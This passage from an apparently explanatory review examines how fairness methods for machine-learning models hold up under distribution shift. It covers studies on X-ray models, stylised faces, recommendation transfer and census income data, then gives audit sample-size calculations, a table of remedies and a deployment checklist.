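Other recent studies remove group information but do not test the result at an unseen hospital. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used frozen image models and removed the information about age, sex and race that a linear classifier could read. They then trained small classifiers on the result and tested them on other patients in the same Stanford collection. With the medical vision-language model BiomedCLIP, the underdiagnosis gap between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 16.7 to 5.4 points. With RAD-DINO, a model trained on X-rays, it fell only from 13.6 to 10.1. A non-linear probe could still recover more about age from RAD-DINO than from BiomedCLIP (an AUC of 0.69 against 0.56), which may be why RAD-DINO's gap shrank less.

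The correction did not help every group. With BiomedCLIP, the underdiagnosis rate for patients aged 80 or over went from 2.7 points below the largest group's to 3.5 points above it. The researchers also used the test patients' records to decide what to subtract, which a hospital could not do for future patients. Askari and Golnari found a different pattern of unfairness in the NIH collection, but they did not try the correction there.

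*AdFair-CLIP* (2025) adds an adversary to the training of a vision-language model and transfers the model from a Boston hospital to Stanford. But it fine-tunes the model on 10% of the labelled Stanford data, so it tests adaptation with labelled data from the target hospital.

The word "domain" can also mislead, because it does not always mean a hospital. In *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records*, Lu and Xu (2026) report that their method reduced demographic parity and equalised odds gaps by more than 25% on average in unseen domains. Their records come from 130 American hospitals, but the domains are racial groups. They trained the model on patients of one race and tested its readmission predictions on patients of the others, without holding out any hospital.

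## How should a model be chosen and tested before it is used elsewhere?

In most experiments so far, the researchers who proposed a method also chose the competing methods and their settings. Results are less favourable when many methods are compared under common rules. In *MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark for medical images, no method was significantly better than plain training, on source data or in an unseen domain. Some methods that ranked above plain training at the source ranked below it in the unseen domain. However, the benchmark scored models by AUC, overall and by group, which may not reflect an improvement in error rates at the threshold a hospital uses.

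Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) came to a similar conclusion in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, which used seven image datasets but did not test transfer between domains. They compared about a dozen methods, including LAFTR, with carefully tuned plain training, and most did not reliably beat it. The optimiser and learning rate affected fairness as well as accuracy, so a fairness method can look good simply because the plain model it is compared with was poorly tuned. The exception among the methods was data augmentation, which alters the training images and often improved both accuracy and fairness. This agrees with An and colleagues' face experiment, where most of the benefit seemed to come from altering source images.

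### Faces in four styles

*Face4FairShifts* tests transfer between image styles. Its dataset contains 100,000 faces in four styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches), labelled for 15 attributes such as age, race, glasses and hair. The paper held out each style in turn, trained models on the other three to predict whether a person looked elderly, and averaged the results over styles and three runs. The equalised odds gap below is the difference in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates. It is given first between men and women, then between Black people and everyone else.

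| Method | Accuracy, gender test | Gap, gender | Accuracy, race test | Gap, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues' consistency training | 78.9% | 0.143 | 72.3% | 0.169 |
| EIIL | 76.1% | 0.152 | 69.1% | 0.153 |
| FVAE | 74.6% | 0.154 | 72.8% | 0.177 |
| FATDM | 81.4% | 0.152 | 73.3% | 0.145 |
| FLAIR | 82.3% | 0.148 | 74.2% | 0.151 |
| FEDORA | 82.2% | 0.132 | 74.5% | 0.146 |

The ranking depends on the attribute. FATDM had the smallest gap for race but tied for the second largest for gender. FEDORA did well on both, but some of the benchmark's creators also developed FEDORA and FLAIR, so the comparison is not fully independent.

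The fairness comparison doesn't include a plain model, so it cannot show whether any of these methods made predictions fairer than plain training. The methods do seem less accurate than plain training, which was right 88.0% of the time in a separate test with the same label and held-out styles. But a model can be that accurate while finding almost none of the elderly faces. Another method in that test did so, with 88.2% accuracy and an F1 score of only 4%. These two figures imply that about 12% of the faces are elderly, so a model that never predicted "elderly" would be about 88% accurate with no fairness gap. All six fairness methods were less accurate than that.

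Testing on new styles may have widened the gender gap. Five older fairness methods, trained and tested on all four styles mixed together, had demographic parity gaps for gender of 0.07 to 0.09. The six methods above, tested on held-out styles, had gaps of about 0.13 to 0.15. The difference was much smaller for race. In both comparisons the methods differ as well as the data, so the new styles may not be the cause.

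### When transfer is worse than no transfer

If the target has labels, a developer can also train on the target alone. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Knowledge Transfer*, made this comparison for recommendation systems, which might, for example, use someone's video history to suggest articles. Their fairness gap is the difference between two groups in the quality of recommendations. They prove that

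target gap ≤ L × (S + G + 2D)

S is the Wasserstein distance between the groups' representations in the source domain, and D is the distance between the two domains. G is the sum, over both groups and both domains, of each group's distance from the overall distribution in that domain. L measures how sharply recommendation quality responds to changes in the representation. If the right-hand side is no larger than the gap of a model trained only on the target, transfer cannot make fairness worse.

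The condition is sufficient but very strict, and the source terms in it are unnecessary. G already contains the two groups' distances from the overall target distribution. By the triangle inequality, those two distances add up to at least the distance between the groups in the target, so L times their sum is already a valid bound. The theorem therefore doesn't show that unfairness in the source causes unfairness in the target, and that claim depends on the experiments.

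Transfer widened the gender gap on data from QQ Browser users compared with training on the target domain alone. Reducing the disparity in the source domain narrowed the gap, but it remained larger than without transfer.

The gender gap in recall (the share of relevant items that appeared in the top ten) varied from 0.036 to 0.111 across five standard transfer models, while overall recall was only 0.20 to 0.27. Age gaps were 0.013 to 0.020. Zhao and colleagues gave the disadvantaged group harder training examples and balanced how much each group gained from the other domain. This reduced the gender gap in all five models, to between 0.0005 and 0.039. On a second dataset, where the gaps were already tiny, the same method increased one gap from 0.0013 to 0.0025.

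### Why λ chosen on source data can mislead

A developer without target labels has to choose the penalty weight λ on source data, but results on source data may be a poor guide to results on the target. For example, in *How Robust is Your Fairness?*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) trained income models on the Adult census data, collected before 1996, and tested them on census data from 2014 and 2015. The table shows the equalised odds gap between men and women in percentage points, again as the sum of two differences.

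| Training | Source | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 15.5 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| LAFTR | 12.0 | 14.0 | 14.8 |
| Adversary on the predictions | 5.9 | 8.3 | 10.2 |
| Curvature matching | 4.8 | 6.3 | 8.2 |

LAFTR's 3.5-point advantage over plain training had disappeared by 2015. The two fairest models in the source were still the fairest in 2015, so the source gap was of some use as a guide, but it understated their 2015 gaps by over 3 points. For the adversary on the predictions, the paper also gives a second 2015 figure, 12.4, without explaining the difference.

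Raising λ directly affects only the source gap, and it can increase or decrease how much each group's error rate changes between domains. On data about crime in American communities, Wang and colleagues added noise to the test inputs and varied the adversary's weight. The gap was 66.5 points with a weight of 0.1, 28.7 with 1 and 33.2 with 10. Plain training had a gap of 60.1, so the weakest penalty appeared to be worse than none. They chose the weight of their curvature term using results on noisy test data, which a developer could not do for an unseen domain.

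Choosing the model with the smallest measured gap also favors models whose gaps were underestimated by chance. Suppose ten values of λ all produce models with a true gap of 5 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 2.5 points, as it would with about 500 positive cases per group. If the errors are independent, the smallest of the ten measured gaps will be about 1 point on average, so the developer would choose that model and expect a gap of 1 point instead of 5. Measuring all ten models on the same people makes the errors similar and reduces this effect, but only testing the chosen model on a fresh sample removes it.

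A developer with several source domains can simulate the transfer by holding out one domain at a time, then choosing the λ that makes the largest fairness gap across the held-out domains as small as possible. With only one source domain, it may be better to choose the model that encodes the least about the sensitive attribute, as in the comparison of X-ray models.

It also helps to rule out models that are fair only because they perform badly for everyone. Tan and colleagues first look for models that are at least as accurate as a well-tuned plain model for every group, then choose the one with the smallest accuracy gap. If the plain model is right for 92% of one group and 84% of the other, they would prefer a model with 92% and 87% to one with 85% and 84%, even though the second has a smaller gap.

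### Training gaps that understate test gaps

The gap on the training data is an even worse guide, because a network can appear fair on that data by memorising it. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained networks on COMPAS and measured the demographic parity gap on training and test data from the same population. The test gap was larger than the training gap for every method, especially when there was little training data. Some fairness penalties doubled the difference between the two gaps compared with plain training.

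Their theory relates this excess to the sizes of the groups. For n training records, of which n₀ and n₁ come from the two groups, one version of the bound is

expected excess ≤ √( (n/2) × (1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2))² × I )

The term I is the mutual information between the trained weights and the training records' inputs and groups, so it is large when the network memorises individual records. With 1,000 records and the same I, the bound is 2.7 times as large for groups of 900 and 100 as for two groups of 500. For equalised odds, the bound depends on the number of records in the smallest combination of label and group, which can be much smaller than either group.

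Laakom and colleagues drew half of each training batch from each group. With 2,500 training records and an HSIC penalty, the test gap between men and women fell from 0.098 to 0.008. With a penalty on the difference between the groups' average predictions, it fell from 0.026 to 0.003.

The HSIC result probably has more to do with the strength of the penalty than with less overfitting. HSIC seems to give small groups little weight, so balancing the batches would make the penalty stronger. A larger λ might have had a similar effect. If overfitting were the main cause, the HSIC gap should shrink with more data, but without balanced batches it was 0.101 with 250 records and 0.098 with 2,500.

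### How many cases an audit needs

Before using a model in the target domain, a developer should measure its gap there on labelled cases. If the two groups have true positive rates t₀ and t₁, and the audit includes n₀ and n₁ positive cases, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

1.96 × √( t₀(1 − t₀)/n₀ + t₁(1 − t₁)/n₁ )

The table applies this formula to true positive rates near 0.8. An audit detects a gap if the measured difference is larger than the margin.

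| Positive cases per group | 95% margin | Chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.1 points | 14% |
| 500 | 5.0 points | 51% |
| 1,000 | 3.5 points | 80% |
| 2,000 | 2.5 points | 98% |

An audit supports the claim that the gap is below 5 points only if the measured gap plus the margin of error is below 5. With 100 positive cases per group, this is impossible even if the measured gap is zero. With 2,000, the measured gap must be below about 2.5 points. Small audits can also make fair models look unfair. With 100 cases per group, a perfectly fair model has an average measured gap of 4.5 points, because chance differences in either direction count as gaps. A reported gap of 4 points at that size is consistent with both perfect fairness and a true gap of 15 points.

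Many published improvements are smaller than these margins. Wang and colleagues tested curvature matching on sets of 1,000 celebrity faces, where it beat the next best method by less than 3 points under each shift. Even if each of the four combinations of label and group had 250 images, the margin of error on a single error-rate difference would be about 7 points. The margin for comparing two methods can be smaller because both classify the same images, but the researchers would need to calculate it from the images on which the methods disagree.

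The number of people to label is much larger than the number of positive cases. Suppose 10% of patients belong to group 1, and 10% of each group have the disease. A random sample of 10,000 patients contains about 100 positive cases from group 1 and 900 from group 0. The margin is then 8.3 points, so the extra 800 cases from group 0 help only a little. Reaching 2,000 positive cases in group 1 would take about 200,000 patients. Sampling the groups equally would reduce this to 40,000.

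These figures assume independent cases, but ten X-rays of one patient provide less information than one X-ray from each of ten patients. Testing many combinations of labels and attributes also produces false alarms. Testing 16 fair combinations at the 95% level would show a false gap in 0.8 of them on average.

### What other remedies need

A dependence penalty is only one of several options, and the choice depends largely on the available data.

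| Remedy | Data it needs | Where the evidence favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence penalty | Source labels and groups | A strong, accidental link between group and label, or several source domains when combined with domain alignment |
| Reweighting or balanced batches | Source labels and groups | The same kind of link, or a very small group |
| Robust optimisation | Source labels and groups | New proportions of known groups |
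| Flatter-loss training | Source labels, and groups for some versions | Mild shifts, such as a few years |
| Data augmentation | Source labels and realistic alterations | Images, if the alterations resemble the shift |
| New thresholds | Target inputs and groups, plus labels for equalised odds | Changed base rates with otherwise stable inputs |

Robust optimisation usually means training to reduce the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. This protects against changes in the mix of groups, since no mixture can have a higher average loss than its worst group. It offers no such protection against new kinds of input. In the accuracy tests of *Face4FairShifts*, one such method classified gender correctly for 56% of faces in unseen styles, compared with 79% for plain training. But it did almost as badly on ordinary photographs, where plain training reached 88%, so its training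 had probably failed. If only group proportions will change, the weighted mixtures of classifiers proposed by Taturyan and colleagues offer a more specific guarantee.

Flatter-loss training looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss, on the idea that small changes in the data will then have little effect too. Curvature matching adapts this to fairness by estimating how sharply the loss curves around each person's record and using MMD to make the distribution of these estimates similar in both groups. Wang and colleagues combine it with an adversary, so their results support the combination rather than curvature matching alone.

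*Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2023) instead penalises how much each group's average prediction can rise when the model's weights change by up to a fixed amount. The paper justifies this with a theorem that any distribution shift has the same effect on the average loss as some change in the weights. However, that change may be larger than the limit used in training, and an equal average loss does not imply equal rates for each group.

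The method was tested on census data, with high income as the label and gender as the sensitive attribute. Each cell gives accuracy and then the demographic parity gap in percentage points.

| Training | 2016 to 2018 | Michigan to California |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.8%, 3.3 | 75.6%, 5.2 |
| Parity penalty on predictions | 77.7%, 2.1 | 75.5%, 2.9 |
| Adversary on predictions | 75.9%, 2.4 | 73.4%, 1.0 |
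| An and colleagues' consistency training | 76.4%, 2.8 | 74.3%, 5.1 |
| Flatter-loss method | 77.5%, 1.4 | 74.6%, 1.4 |

The flatter-loss method was clearly the fairest for shifts over time. For shifts between states, the adversary had a slightly smaller gap, but the difference was within the variation between runs, and the adversary was less accurate. On Adult data with artificial shifts, the flatter-loss method's gap rose from 0.4 to 1.8 points as the shift grew, while the gap with a simple parity penalty stayed near 3.7. In *MEDFAIR*, a more general flatter-loss method called SWAD ranked highest but was not significantly better than plain training.

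Setting new thresholds is the easiest remedy because the developer doesn't have to retrain the model. Asiaee and Aryan showed that unlabelled target data are enough to restore demographic parity when only base rates change. To equalise true positive rates, the developer needs about as many labelled positive cases from the target as an audit would. With 100 positive cases per group, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 11 percentage points, so the new thresholds can easily leave a true gap of several points. The developer must then audit the thresholds on different cases, since the gap on the cases used to set them will be close to zero by design.

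### A checklist before and after deployment

1. Name the likely shift. Compare group proportions and inputs between source and target, and ask local staff whether equipment, base rates or the definition of the label have changed. If several have changed at once, no single correction is likely to be enough.
2. Choose the criterion before training. Equalised odds is the more stable choice if base rates will change, and demographic parity if the definition of the label will change. Decide at the same time how large a gap is acceptable.
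3. Probe the representation with linear and flexible classifiers. The probe needs group memberships but no labels, so a developer can also train one on unlabelled target data. If it predicts the attribute much better there than in the source, the separation has not carried over.
4. Audit each group in the target, including combinations such as older women if there are enough cases. Report the number of positive and negative cases per group and the margin of error with every gap. Include a well-tuned plain model and, if there are enough labels, a model trained only on the target.
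5. Repeat the audit after deployment. Selection rates need no labels, so a developer can check them every month. With 1,000 people per group and selection rates near 10%, the margin on the monthly difference is about 2.6 points. Error rates take longer, and some outcomes never appear. A lender, for instance, learns whether accepted applicants repay but not whether rejected ones would have, so measuring true positive rates requires lending to a random sample of the people the model would reject.
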